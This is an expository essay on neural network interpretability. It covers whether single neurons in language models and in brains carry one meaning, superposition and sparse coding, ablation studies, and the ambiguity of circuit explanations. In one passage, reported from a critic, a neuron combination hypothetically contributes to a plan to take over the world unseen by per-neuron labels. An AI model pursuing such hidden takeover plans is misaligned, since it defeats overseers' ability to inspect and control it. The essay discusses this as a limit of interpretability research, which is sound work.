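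According to Cammarata, a network puts things on the same neuron because it treats them as similar. This is nearly the opposite of superposition, which groups features because they rarely occur together. In a large language model, he found a neuron that responded mostly to "pr" but also to encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. The mixture looked arbitrary until he decoded the addresses and found words containing "pr". Translating the Bengali also led back to "pr".

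The two accounts make different predictions about training. If Cammarata is right, a neuron should respond to fewer things early in training, and each new response should be close to an existing one. If features share neurons only because they rarely occur together, some neurons should pick up new meanings unrelated to their old ones. A few well-chosen examples can't establish which kind of mixture is more common, since a single neuron may contain both.

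### Why 1.7 percent did not become 90 percent

Cammarata also reports preliminary audits of two language models. Hindustan Times reports that he used modern AI tools to examine a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL and judged that about 70 percent had one main meaning. The margin of error from sampling alone is about four percentage points. For Qwen3-32B, a newer and larger model, the essay estimates that about 90 percent of poles have one main job, often with small offshoots. Another 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained.

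Some readers took this to mean that the share of neurons researchers can interpret had risen from 1.7 to 90 percent. The thezvi post warns that the two figures aren't directly comparable, because they come from different models and the newer one has far more neurons, so each neuron can be more specialised. They also measure different things. A gated neuron with one clear meaning at its positive pole and an unrelated one at its negative pole counts as two successes in the audit of poles, but it could be classed as polysemantic in a count of whole neurons.

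The GPT-2 XL audit at least uses the same model as the 2023 study, so most of the change from 1.7 to 70 percent must come from the tools and the standard. To see how much the standard can matter, suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 on one token in a thousand, always for the same concept, and an activation of about 1 on a fifth of all other tokens, for no obvious reason.

- Someone who looks at its strongest activations sees a single concept and concludes that the neuron has one main job.
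- An explanation that names this concept perfectly accounts for only about 37 percent of the variance, because the weak activations are so common. The neuron fails the 2023 test, which required more than half.

Both judgments are correct answers to different questions. This is more than a theoretical possibility, since the neurons Shabalin and Piotrowski tested also looked clear at high activations and much less clear over the full range.

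Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, makes a similar criticism. IBTimes UK reports that he found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks the essay's definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. Cammarata would treat the neuron for "iy" and "do it yourself" as one neuron with a few grouped meanings. But its activation alone doesn't distinguish between those meanings, either for a researcher or for the next layer. Explaining how the meanings came to be grouped doesn't solve this problem if a unit ought to mean the same thing on every input.

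The audits would also be more convincing with a control in which the same people and AI tools judged random directions in Qwen3-32B. A score of 90 percent for neurons would be much less impressive if they found one main job for 60 percent of the random directions than if they found one for 5 percent.

Cammarata called his essay a working hypothesis and promised an accompanying technical paper. *Neurons as an interpretable basis*, by Curt Tigges, Cammarata and others, followed in November 2026 and may be that paper. Shilov and colleagues describe it as evidence that computation in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, involves few neurons at a time. The paper also gives short descriptions that predict when a neuron will be strongly active, but these again don't explain the weaker activations.

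Tigges, Cammarata and the Shilov team all published this work through Goodfire, an interpretability company that investors valued at $1.25 billion in February 2026. SVDaily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025) describes the company's main product as a platform that "decodes the neurons inside of an AI model", so Goodfire has an interest in neurons being easy to read, which is a reason to want replications from elsewhere. Shabalin and Piotrowski's study is a partial replication. Anthropic had reason to hope for the opposite result after working on dictionaries for so long, but it is also an investor in Goodfire, and the study supports a more modest claim than Cammarata's.

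Even if the audits were right, Nanda would still worry that researchers might understand part of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it, and that a neuron can have a different role in combination with others. In an example from Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects might contribute to a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks, which neither neuron's description would suggest.

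Cammarata answers that explanations constrain one another, as the words in a crossword do, so understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts that seem important. He expects a broad concept such as deception to break down into smaller components that researchers will find only by mapping the neurons around it. He suggests that this might be most of what interpretability needs, but calls the idea highly speculative. The six neurons for "an" show why a map of single neurons would not be enough. Correct labels for all six would not have revealed that the model could do without any one of them, or that removing all six would change its next word.

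## Do biological neurons show superposition?

Cammarata and his critics disagree about whether superposition explains the mixed responses of artificial neurons, but some neuroscientists already assume that it occurs in brains. Ba (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, writes that biological neurons typically encode several concepts in superposition, and he applies the term to any cell that responds to more than one thing. AI researchers make a stronger claim about their models, and that claim is much harder to establish in an animal.

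### Three conditions

For a brain area to show superposition in the AI researchers' sense, three things would have to be true:

1. It represents more features than it has dimensions.
2. The directions of those features overlap.
3. Few enough features are present at once for a decoder to recover each of them.

If every feature has a direction, the first condition implies the second, because a space can't have more perpendicular directions than dimensions. But directions can also overlap when there are enough dimensions for them all to be perpendicular, so finding an overlap doesn't establish the first condition.

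The third condition applies to features rather than neurons. If each feature's direction involves every neuron, most neurons will be active even when only a few features are present. Researchers therefore can't treat dense firing as evidence against superposition or sparse firing as evidence for it.

Mixed selectivity alone doesn't meet any of the conditions for superposition. The two rotated neurons for wheels and windows had mixed selectivity, but they represented two features along two perpendicular directions. In the XOR example, adding a third neuron for the combination also added a third dimension. Rigotti and colleagues recorded 237 cells in monkeys that faced 24 task conditions, so there were far more cells than conditions to represent.

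Recording more conditions would not solve the problem, because a recording usually covers a few hundred cells out of millions. A small sample can make perpendicular directions appear to overlap. Suppose an area has four cells and represents two features:

feature A = (1, 1, 1, 1)

feature B = (1, 1, −1, −1)

These directions are perpendicular, since 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 0. But an experimenter who records only the first two cells sees (1, 1) for both features and can't tell them apart. Similarly, 100,000 features could have perpendicular directions in a brain area of ten million cells, but in a sample of 500 cells most of those directions would have to overlap. The experimenter would find more features than recorded dimensions even though the whole area had enough dimensions for all of them.

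Nor can researchers find the number of features by measuring the dimensionality of the activity. A common measure, which Bereska and colleagues mention as a relative of their own, is the participation ratio:

(v₁ + v₂ + …)² / (v₁² + v₂² + …)

Each v is the variance along one principal component. If two components have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio is 2. The pentagon of five features in two dimensions would also give 2, because the measure counts dimensions, not the features packed into them. Even the number of dimensions is uncertain in a large brain area. In 2019 Carsen Stringer, Marius Pachitariu and their colleagues recorded about 10,000 cells at a time in the visual cortex of mice. The variance fell gradually from one component to the next, with no obvious cutoff for counting dimensions.

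### Sparse coding in the visual cortex

Long before anyone trained a sparse autoencoder on a language model, neuroscientists used the same idea to explain the visual cortex. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field looked for a way to describe small patches of natural photographs as sums of a few patterns. Their method minimises

cost = |image − (a₁φ₁ + a₂φ₂ + …)|² + λ(S(a₁) + S(a₂) + …)

Each φ is a pattern of light and dark, and each a is the activity of the unit that contributes it. The two terms are a reconstruction error and a sparsity penalty, as in a sparse autoencoder, and S is a function such as |a| or log(1 + a²). For each patch, the computer searches for the activities that minimize the sum of the two terms. It then adjusts the patterns slightly to reduce the remaining error and repeats this with other patches.

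A sparse autoencoder replaces this search with a single pass through its encoder. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) cite a proof that this method can't recover sparse features as well as the best search can. They suggest this limitation may be one reason dictionaries trained on the same data differ.

Olshausen and Field obtained small striped patterns, each at one place and one angle, much like the bars that excite Hubel and Wiesel's simple cells, although the program was given no information about cells or edges. Principal component analysis of the same photographs gives patterns that spread over the whole image patch, so the sparsity penalty mattered. The result supports Barlow's second dogma, that the senses represent a stimulus as completely as they can with few active cells.

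The 1996 network had 192 patterns for patches of 256 pixels. In 1997, Olshausen and Field extended the method to overcomplete sets, which have more patterns than the input has dimensions. They argued that the primary visual cortex is overcomplete too, and estimated that in cats it has about 25 outputs for every input. In humans, each optic nerve has roughly a million fibres, and the primary visual cortex has well over a hundred million cells.

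An overcomplete cortex differs from superposition, although both involve more features than dimensions. In superposition the neurons are the scarce dimensions, whereas an overcomplete cortex has plenty of neurons. Suppose an eye sends the pentagon's five features along two nerve fibres to a cortex with five cells. The features overlap in the fibres, but the cortex can give each one its own cell. The cortex then plays the role of the sparse autoencoder, and the optic nerve plays the role of the layer it unpacks.

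Heap and colleagues describe Olshausen and Field's work as finding "superposition" in visual data under another name. This is fair for the images, since each is a sum of overlapping patterns, but each cell in the model's cortex has one pattern. The real visual cortex may represent more features than it has cells, but the sparse coding model is not a reason to think so.

### Few receptors, many odours

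Smell is a better place to look for superposition because researchers can count the dimensions. A receptor cell in the nose or antenna normally has one type of receptor, and all cells of a type send their signals to the same place in the brain. Extra cells of the same type make the signal more reliable but don't add a dimension. A fruit fly has about 50 types, a human about 400 and a mouse about 1,000. Far more molecules have a smell than there are receptor types in any of these animals.

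The directions that represent different odorants also overlap. In 2006 Elissa Hallem and John Carlson tested 24 of the fly's receptors with 110 odorants and found that many receptors responded to several odorants and many odorants activated several receptors. At most 24 directions can be mutually perpendicular in 24 dimensions, so some of the 110 had to overlap.

Whether an odour is sparse enough to recover depends on the number of molecules in it. The compressed sensing rule, a constant times k log(d/k), gives a rough idea if k is that number and d is the number of possible molecules. With d at 10,000 and the constant set to 1, the rule gives:

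| Molecules in the mixture | Receptor types needed |
|---|---|
| 5 | 38 |
| 10 | 69 |
| 80 | 386 |

A fly could therefore barely identify the molecules in a mixture of five, and a human could identify many more. These figures are optimistic, since the real constant is probably larger and receptors don't simply add up their inputs. For example, one molecule can block a receptor that another would activate. People also do much worse than the rule allows. David Laing and G. W. Francis reported in 1989 that people can rarely pick out more than three or four odours in a mixture. The receptors may carry information that the rest of the brain doesn't use.

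It is also unclear what should count as a feature. Coffee gives off hundreds of kinds of molecules, which usually occur together. If a nose has to detect coffee but not each molecule in it, they count as one feature instead of hundreds.

Insects appear to unpack the receptor code at a later stage. In the fly, signals from the 50 channels reach about 2,000 Kenyon cells on each side of the brain. Each Kenyon cell takes input from a largely random set of about six channels. A single large inhibitory cell then suppresses all but the most strongly driven Kenyon cells, so only 5 to 10 percent respond to a typical odour. In 2014 Andrew Lin and his colleagues blocked this inhibition. More Kenyon cells then responded to each odour, and flies that had learned to avoid one odour had trouble telling it from similar ones, though not from very different ones. The experiment shows that the fly depends on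 the sparse code, which reading out the neural activity alone could not show.

The Kenyon cells don't recover a list of molecules, because each responds to a combination of channels. Still, the fly's receptors come closer to meeting all three conditions than any other part of a brain described here. But their overlaps depend on the shapes of receptor proteins, which evolved over millions of years, whereas training arranges a language model's features. Smell therefore shows that a brain can work with a compressed code, but it is weak evidence that the cortex learns one.

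### Unmixing recorded activity

Researchers have tried to separate the features in recordings from the cortex and hippocampus with methods like those used on AI models. In 2023 David Klindt, Sophia Sanborn and their colleagues looked for "virtual neurons", weighted combinations of recorded cells. They scored each real or virtual neuron by the visual similarity of the images that strongly activated it, using an automatic measure they had checked against human judgments. In artificial image networks, the virtual neurons were on average easier to interpret than the real ones. The results were largely similar in three sets of brain recordings.

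This is evidence that interpretable directions need not line up with single cells. But a rotation alone would produce the same result, so the evidence doesn't show that there are more features than dimensions or that their directions overlap.

Klindt and colleagues later developed a broader theory, which *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* (Klindt, O'Neill et al., 2026) presents as a link between AI models and brains. The first step is a theorem that a network trained to classify objects will represent the underlying features linearly if it reaches the best possible solution. In the second step, sparse coding separates features whose directions overlap. But Klindt and colleagues point out that the theorem assumes as many dimensions as features, so it covers only the case in which superposition isn't needed. Nobody has yet extended it to networks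 with more features than dimensions. The theorem also assumes a training procedure that brains are not known to use.

DUNL, a method Ba and his collaborators published in 2025, separates the components of a single neuron's response by modeling its firing rate over time as a sum of a few standard responses, each with its own shape, starting time and strength. In one use, it split the activity of dopamine neurons into a part for salience (how noticeable an event is) and a part for value.

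In an invented example, each unit of salience changes a cell's spike count by (3, 1, 0) over three successive moments, relative to its usual rate, and each unit of value changes it by (0, 1, 2). An event with a salience of 1 and a value of 2 produces a change of (3, 3, 4). If the value is −1 instead, the change is (3, 0, −2). Salience and value can both be recovered from this one cell because their effects follow different patterns over time.

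The cell clearly responds to two things, but three moments give three dimensions, which is enough to represent two components without superposition. The researchers also used DUNL on rodents' responses to whisker movements and to pulses of odour. Ba notes that a person usually has to label the components, and he asks whether the components are really the ground truth.

Some researchers have also begun to use sparse autoencoders in neuroscience. *Beyond Black Boxes* (Freeman, Shamash and colleagues, 2025) applied one to POYO+, a transformer (the type of network used in most language models) trained on recordings from the visual cortex of 256 mice. POYO+ uses the activity of a mouse's cells to predict things such as the direction and frequency of moving stripes on a screen. On the way to each prediction, it produces a list of 64 numbers. The autoencoder rebuilt this list from a dictionary of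 192 units, with about 20 active at a time.

The median number in the original list responded to 90 percent of the combinations of direction and frequency, while the median dictionary unit responded to 40 percent. Inserting the autoencoder into the model lowered its accuracy from about 45 percent to just over 40 percent. Chance accuracy was 12.5 percent for direction and 20 percent for frequency. Removing the units for a variable made the model worse at predicting that variable.

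These findings describe POYO+, but they don't establish how a mouse's cells represent stripes. A transformer can combine the signals of many cells into each of its 64 numbers, so each number could mix several features even if every cell represented only one.

*NLDisco* describes applying sparse autoencoders directly to the recordings to find units that match an animal's behavior or surroundings. This avoids the extra network, but a dictionary with more units than cells still wouldn't be evidence of superposition, because the researcher chooses its size. Heap and colleagues used language models with random weights as a control. A comparable control for a brain would be to simulate cells that each respond to one variable, then check that the method doesn't detect superposition in them.

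### Words in the human hippocampus

The most direct claim of superposition in a brain is in *Polysemanticity in Human Hippocampal Neurons* (Yan and Hayden, 2026). Fifteen epilepsy patients with electrodes in the hippocampus listened to 47 minutes of spoken stories (7,346 words) while the researchers recorded from 498 cells. The researchers represented the meaning of each noun with 100 numbers derived from GPT-2, and fitted each cell's firing as a weighted sum of those numbers. With these weights, they could predict how each cell would respond to 50,000 other nouns.

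The nouns predicted to excite a cell most came from several separate regions of meaning and tended to be less alike than nouns chosen at random. We would expect this if the hippocampus shares cells among concepts that rarely occur together, as Elhage and colleagues' toy networks did. We would expect the opposite from Cammarata's account of artificial neurons, in which each new meaning grows out of a related one.

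Yan and Hayden compared the recordings with simulated concept cells that each responded to between 0.2 and 1 percent of stimuli. The simulated cells were much more selective than the recorded neurons, and the similarity of their responses to different words did not match the words' similarity in meaning. Because the fitting method might favour mixed responses, Yan and Hayden repeated the analysis with a method that favours sparse ones and got the same results.

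However, the data can't establish the first condition. The researchers described meaning with 100 numbers and recorded 498 cells, so there were fewer dimensions of meaning than cells, even in this tiny sample. The evidence that a cell's preferred words are unusually scattered is mixed. The researchers sorted words by the pattern of activity across all the cells and found 13 groups. The words were more scattered in meaning than chance would predict in four groups, more alike in one, and no different from chance in the other eight.

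Words that look unrelated may also be connected for the person who hears them. *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory* describes a hippocampal cell that responded to pictures of an aeroplane and to the actor Leslie Nielsen, who starred in the film *Airplane!* Someone who didn't know the film would call the cell polysemantic. The same review reports that such links can form within hours, when a picture that excites a cell is paired with one that doesn't. GPT-2 has no access to a patient's personal associations, so it may place two words far apart when the patient's brain does not.

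The cells fired for many words. Their average selectivity was 0.37, on a scale from 0 (equal firing to every word) to 1 (firing to only one word). Dense firing is compatible with sparse features, as explained above, and Yan and Hayden argue that any passage of speech involves only a few of the concepts people can talk about. This is plausible, but they didn't identify the features or count how many were present at once.

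The tuning of individual cells also changed from one story to another in all 15 patients. The similarities between words were partly preserved, with an average correlation of 0.21 between stories, compared with about zero for mismatched words. If the whole pattern of activity rotates between stories, those similarities stay the same but the direction for each concept changes, so a decoder trained on one story might fail on the next. Testing a single decoder across all six stories would be a good way to check the third condition.

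Other tasks seem to produce a sparser code in the hippocampus. *Two kinds of memory signals in neurons of the human hippocampus* describes cells that responded differently to particular words when patients saw them a second time, with few cells responding to each word. Those patients had to remember whether they had seen a word before, while the patients in the story experiment only had to listen. Yan and Hayden suggest that presenting isolated items favours dedicated cells and natural speech favours mixed ones. If so, whether the hippocampus uses superposition may depend on the task.

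### Cells that match single features

In some parts of the brain, single cells correspond surprisingly well to single features. In 2021 Irina Higgins and her colleagues studied recordings from 159 cells in a macaque brain area that specialises in faces, made while the monkeys viewed 2,100 pictures of faces. The researchers also trained an artificial network called a β-VAE on faces, without labels or data from the monkeys. The network learned to rebuild each picture from a short list of numbers, with a penalty that encouraged the numbers to vary independently. It developed units for factors such as age, hair or the direction a face was turned.

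Many of the monkeys' cells closely matched one of these units. Single cells matched single units better in this network than in the other models the researchers tried. If the cells were arbitrary mixtures, there would be little reason to expect them to match the axes of a network never trained on the cells.

This counts against the view that all cortical cells respond to uninterpretable mixtures of features. It is weaker evidence against superposition, because the face area has many more cells than the β-VAE has factors and could represent those factors without superposition. Such cells can also be described another way. In 2017, Le Chang and Doris Tsao reported that about 200 face cells each followed their own direction in a 50-dimensional face space, and most of those directions combined several dimensions.

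Khosla and Williams built on their measure for comparing single neurons in a larger 2024 study with Josh McDermott and Nancy Kanwisher. They found that different people's brains tend to represent sights and sounds along the same axes, and so do different artificial networks. The networks' axes also matched those of the brains. Rotating the axes at random made the match between two systems worse.

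Some of the brain data came from fMRI, which measures blood flow in small blocks of tissue, each containing many thousands of neurons. Shared axes in such data may reflect which neurons lie near one another more than the tuning of any single neuron. Superposition can also occur in a privileged basis, as it did in Elhage and colleagues' toy networks.

### Why separated codes can save energy

James Whittington, Will Dorrell, Surya Ganguli and Timothy Behrens have proposed a reason for neurons to specialise. A firing rate can't be negative, and every spike uses energy. They proved that under certain conditions, a network with these two constraints uses the least energy when each independent feature has its own neurons.

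An example with two neurons shows why. Suppose two features, x and y, can each be 1 or −1, and all four combinations are equally common. With separate neurons, each firing rate needs 1 added to it to stay non-negative:

neuron 1 = x + 1

neuron 2 = y + 1

Rotating the features by 45 degrees gives two mixed neurons. The sum x + y can be as low as −2, so these neurons need a larger constant:

neuron 1 = (x + y)/√2 + √2

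neuron 2 = (x − y)/√2 + √2

A neuron's energy here is the average of its squared firing rate. A separate neuron has rates of 0 or 2, so its average energy is 2 and the total for both neurons is 4. A mixed neuron has rates of 0, 1.41, 1.41 and 2.83 on the four combinations, so its average energy is 3 and the total is 6. Both codes contain the same information, but the mixed one uses 50 percent more energy because its neurons have to fire faster on average to avoid negative rates.

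The result depends on which combinations actually occur. Now suppose that only one feature is ever non-zero at a time, so (x, y) is (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1):

| Combinations that occur | Energy with separate neurons | Energy with mixed neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Both features always non-zero | 4 | 6 |
| Only one feature non-zero at a time | 3 | 2 |

Because x + y now stays between −1 and 1, the mixed neurons need a constant of only 0.71 and become the more efficient option. This is only one case, and features that are either present or absent can favour separate neurons even when they never occur together. But the result agrees with later work by Dorrell, Whittington and others, who found that the range of combinations that occur can matter more than whether the features are statistically independent.

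The argument also compares codes that have enough neurons for every feature. If features outnumber neurons, each feature can't have its own neuron. The need to save energy can therefore explain why a brain with spare neurons would keep features separate, but it can't rule out packing features together where neurons are scarce.

*Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context* reports that when patients answered different questions about pictures, largely separate groups of cells in the medial temporal lobe represented the pictures and the questions. Only 50 cells represented particular combinations of the two. The researchers think this separation makes it easier to apply what is known about a picture in a new context.

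In the story experiment, by contrast, about a quarter of the cells showed a clear response only when the analysis allowed the surrounding words to change what a cell responded to. Whittington and colleagues' theory may help explain the difference, because an experimenter can pair any question with any picture, while words and contexts in a story don't combine freely. This explanation is speculative, since the two studies also differed in their tasks and analysis methods.

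### Do cortical cells fall into categories?

If each cell had one role, cells with the same role should form clusters when grouped by what they respond to. In 2014 David Raposo, Matthew Kaufman and Anne Churchland tested this in the parietal cortex of rats that judged the rate of flashes or clicks. They measured how strongly each cell reflected several task variables, then checked whether the cells most like it were more similar to it than they would be if the variables mixed at random. The cells were no more similar than random mixing would predict, so they did not seem to form categories.

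In 2019, Junya Hirokawa, Adam Kepecs and their colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about the rat's orbitofrontal cortex, which is important for evaluating rewards. Its neurons formed distinct groups, each with its own pattern of responses to variables such as confidence and expected reward.

A much larger analysis suggests that the answer depends on the region. Lorenzo Posani, Stefano Fusi and colleagues examined more than 14,000 units from 43 regions of mouse cortex, recorded while the mice did the same decision task. Across the whole cortex, cells fell into categories because different regions specialise in different things. Within a single region, categories were rare and mostly limited to primary sensory areas. Regions with weaker clustering had higher-dimensional activity, as we would expect from the XOR example.

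The absence of categories among cells is evidence against each cell having a single role, but it doesn't favour superposition over other kinds of mixing. A few task variables mixed at random across thousands of cells would also produce no categories.

### Noise, wiring and cell types

Unlike an artificial neuron, a biological neuron responds differently each time it receives the same input, which makes small overlaps between features hard to detect. Suppose a feature makes a cell fire four extra spikes in a short window, and a neighbouring feature overlaps with it as much as two neighbours in the pentagon do. The neighbour adds only about 1.2 spikes. If the count typically varies by two spikes from trial to trial, a single trial can't reveal the overlap. Averaging 100 trials reduces the uncertainty to 0.2 spikes, but patients and animals rarely see the same thing 100 times, and their cells'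 tuning may change in the meantime.

Noise may also affect which code a network learns. In *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks*, Bricken (2025) trained artificial networks of 10,000 neurons to reconstruct small photographs from versions with random noise added. With more noise, fewer neurons were active at a time, and many came to detect edges or spots, as cells in the visual system do. Noise is unlikely to switch a neuron on or off if the neuron is far from its threshold. The networks stayed sparse after the noise was gradually removed. Noise is therefore one possible explanation for sparse firing in brains, but these networks had about three times as many neurons as input values, so their codes were overcomplete rather than packed.

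Wiring imposes another limit. In an artificial layer, each neuron can usually take input from every neuron in the previous layer, and connection length doesn't matter. A cortical cell typically has several thousand synapses, many of them from nearby cells, and axons take up space and use energy. By Edwards's argument, a feature spread over a million cells might be readable in a large recording but not by any one cell. Khosla and colleagues found that codes with privileged axes can reduce the wiring needed downstream, which gives brains a reason to avoid some mixtures that an AI model could use without penalty.

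Biological neurons are also limited by their type. Most either excite or inhibit the cells they contact, whereas an artificial neuron can have positive weights to some neurons and negative weights to others. The feature directions in AI models depend on this ability to mix signs. To subtract one cortical signal from another, a brain generally needs inhibitory cells in between, which have their own types and connections.

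Even the number of dimensions is harder to define in a brain. An artificial layer has one dimension per neuron, but two biological cells that always fire together provide only one. A single cell may also provide more than one if its spike timing carries information that its firing rate does not, as in the DUNL example. To show that a cortical area represents more features than it has dimensions, researchers will first have to decide which of these differences downstream cells can detect.

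## What would show that one unit is better than another?

Researchers can often decode information that a network hardly uses, such as the motion signal in the monkeys judging colour. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects similar cases from both fields. In people, a decoder can tell the category of a picture from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how the person will categorise it. Language models represent linguistic properties that they don't need for their training task, and a probe's accuracy is not a reliable guide to how much a model depends on the property being decoded.

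Showing that one unit is easier to read than another isn't enough to show that it is better. In 2018, researchers at DeepMind used ablation to test whether the neurons that are easiest to read also matter most.

### Selective neurons under ablation

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, scored each unit of an image classifier by how strongly it preferred one class of image:

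selectivity = (m − r) / (m + r)

Here m is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and r is its average for all the others. A unit that averages 9 for dogs and 1 for everything else scores 0.8. A score of 0 means the unit responds equally to all classes, and a score of 1 means it is active for only one. The researchers then fixed each unit's activation at zero and measured how much worse the network performed.

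A unit's selectivity was a poor predictor of how much damage removing it caused. In a network for handwritten digits, the correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In a network for small photographs it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less, although nearly all of this correlation came from the early layers. Networks that had memorised random labels also broke down faster as units were removed than networks that had learned real ones. The researchers concluded that highly selective units might even be harmful, and that explaining networks by studying such units could be misleading.

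But they measured selectivity for classes, not features, as they point out. Suppose there are ten classes, and a neuron detects fur. It is equally active for cats, dogs, deer and horses and silent for the other six. Its selectivity is only 0.5, although its meaning is clear.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) that averaging accuracy over all classes hides most of the damage from removing a unit. They removed a unit that responds to beds from a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls cut accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points. If that were its only effect, overall accuracy would fall by about 0.14 points (50/365), which is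 easy to miss.

For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. With 365 classes and only 200 test images for each, the largest drop will be partly due to chance, but chance doesn't explain why removing the bed unit lowered accuracy on places with beds. Removing more selective units also caused larger drops in their worst-affected classes. When the researchers removed the five units that mattered most to a class, its accuracy fell by 28 points on average, while removing random units made almost no difference.

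Zhou and colleagues confirmed the earlier finding about overall accuracy, so the two results are compatible. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) also reports that some units matter for most classes, others only for particular classes and some not at all. Whether a single neuron is important therefore depends on the behaviour being explained. For example, the bed unit is a good unit for explaining how the network recognises bedrooms, but not for explaining its overall accuracy.

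A newer result needs the same care. Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, looked for units selective for faces, bodies or scenes in 35 trained image networks, using the pictures that neuroscientists use to find such regions in people. They compared these units with brain scans of eight people who had viewed the same 515 photographs. After correction for noise, the brain's face area responded to the photographs almost identically from person to person (median correlation 0.98). Even the best network's face units fell about 0.32 short of the agreement between people.

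They then tried to predict the brain responses from weighted sums of a network's units. Leaving out the selective units hardly affected the predictions, and using only those units made them much worse. Hu and colleagues cite this study as evidence that selectivity is a poor predictor of a unit's importance for a task. But the study measured how well the units predict human brain scans, so the networks might still need their face units to recognise faces.

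### The Donkey Kong transistor

Methods such as ablation are easier to judge on a system that people already understand. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) chose the MOS 6502, a chip nearly identical to the one in an early Atari games console. They used an exact simulation of its 3,510 transistors and treated three games as if they were an animal's behaviours.

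First they removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any of the remaining few hundred stopped only one or two games. Someone who knew nothing about computers might conclude that a transistor was specialized for Donkey Kong because removing it stopped only that game.

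No transistor on the chip has that job. Each does a small part of some general operation, such as addition, which one game needed and another didn't. In an invented example, Space Invaders adds the binary numbers 01 and 10 as it starts, and Donkey Kong adds 01 and 01. The sums are 11 and 10, and only the second requires carrying, so breaking the transistor that carries would stop only Donkey Kong. The experiment would be accurate, but testing another game that had to carry would show that the label was wrong.

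Tuning curves were misleading for a different reason. Jonas and Kording found some transistors whose switching rate closely followed the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel, much as the firing rate of a cell in the visual cortex follows the angle of a bar. But the transistors they show as examples had no direct part in setting the brightness. They suspect that both the brightness and the switching changed with the stage of the game.

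Studying the whole population of transistors didn't solve the problem either. Non-negative matrix factorisation, which Colin and colleagues used on image classifiers, reduced the transistors' activity to six patterns. Some of these matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. The chip depends on these signals, but finding them does little to explain how it carries out an instruction.

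An engineer would explain the chip by its modules. One module fetches an instruction from memory, another decodes it, and others store numbers or add them. The adder consists of logic gates, and each gate consists of a few transistors. None of the methods recovered this explanation, and most of it doesn't mention particular transistors.

These methods might work better on a brain than they did on the chip. A neuron has thousands of inputs, while a transistor has three terminals. A brain also rarely depends on one cell, but disabling any one of 44 percent of the chip's transistors stopped every game. Jonas and Kording simulated only the start of each game, so their data left out much of what the chip can do. They say lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation. Even so, they see little reason to expect the methods to do better on a brain, and the burden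 of proof is probably on those who do.

### Two circuits in one network

Even with a simple task and complete access to the network, an experimenter may find several explanations that fit equally well. Researchers can find a circuit and then work out what it computes, or they can start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tried both approaches on networks small enough to check almost exhaustively. They trained one network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, on XOR, which outputs yes if exactly one of two inputs is on.

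A test of every possible part of the network by itself found 85 circuits that always gave the right answer. Each circuit's neurons could be labelled as logic gates in about 536 ways on average, for a total of 45,543 interpretations. A second search started from two different algorithms for XOR and looked for places in the network where each would fit. Both fitted perfectly, with 159 placements between them.

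A small invented network shows how this can happen. Its inputs are a and b, and each is 0 or 1. It has four hidden neurons:

neuron 1 = ReLU(a − b)

neuron 2 = ReLU(b − a)

neuron 3 = ReLU(a + b)

neuron 4 = ReLU(a + b − 1)

The output is neuron 1 + neuron 2 + neuron 3 − 2 × neuron 4, and a total above 0.5 counts as a yes.

| a, b | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | Total | Neurons 1 and 2 only | Neurons 3 and 4 only |
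|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neurons 1 and 2 form a circuit that gets every answer right on its own. It checks for a without b and for b without a. Neurons 3 and 4 form another such circuit, but it checks for at least one input and then rules out the case where both are present. The two circuits share no neurons and use different algorithms. Ablating either one leaves every answer correct, so a researcher who found one first could easily dismiss the other as unnecessary.

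A stricter test, requiring a circuit to reproduce the network's total as well as its answer, would help in this case. The whole network gives a total of 2 for a yes, while each circuit gives only 1, so researchers would have to keep all four neurons.

Labels can be ambiguous too. A neuron with the activation 2a + b has the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 when (a, b) is (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). If "on" means 1 or more, the neuron detects whether at least one input is 1. If it means 2 or more, the neuron detects a, and if it means 3, the neuron detects whether both inputs are 1. Any of these labels is acceptable as long as the later neurons can be given labels consistent with it.

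Here a single fixed network has many explanations, whereas in the crab's stomach many circuits can produce the same rhythm in different animals. When Méloux and colleagues increased the width of the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logical rules at once, up to four, reduced the number, presumably because the network had less spare capacity.

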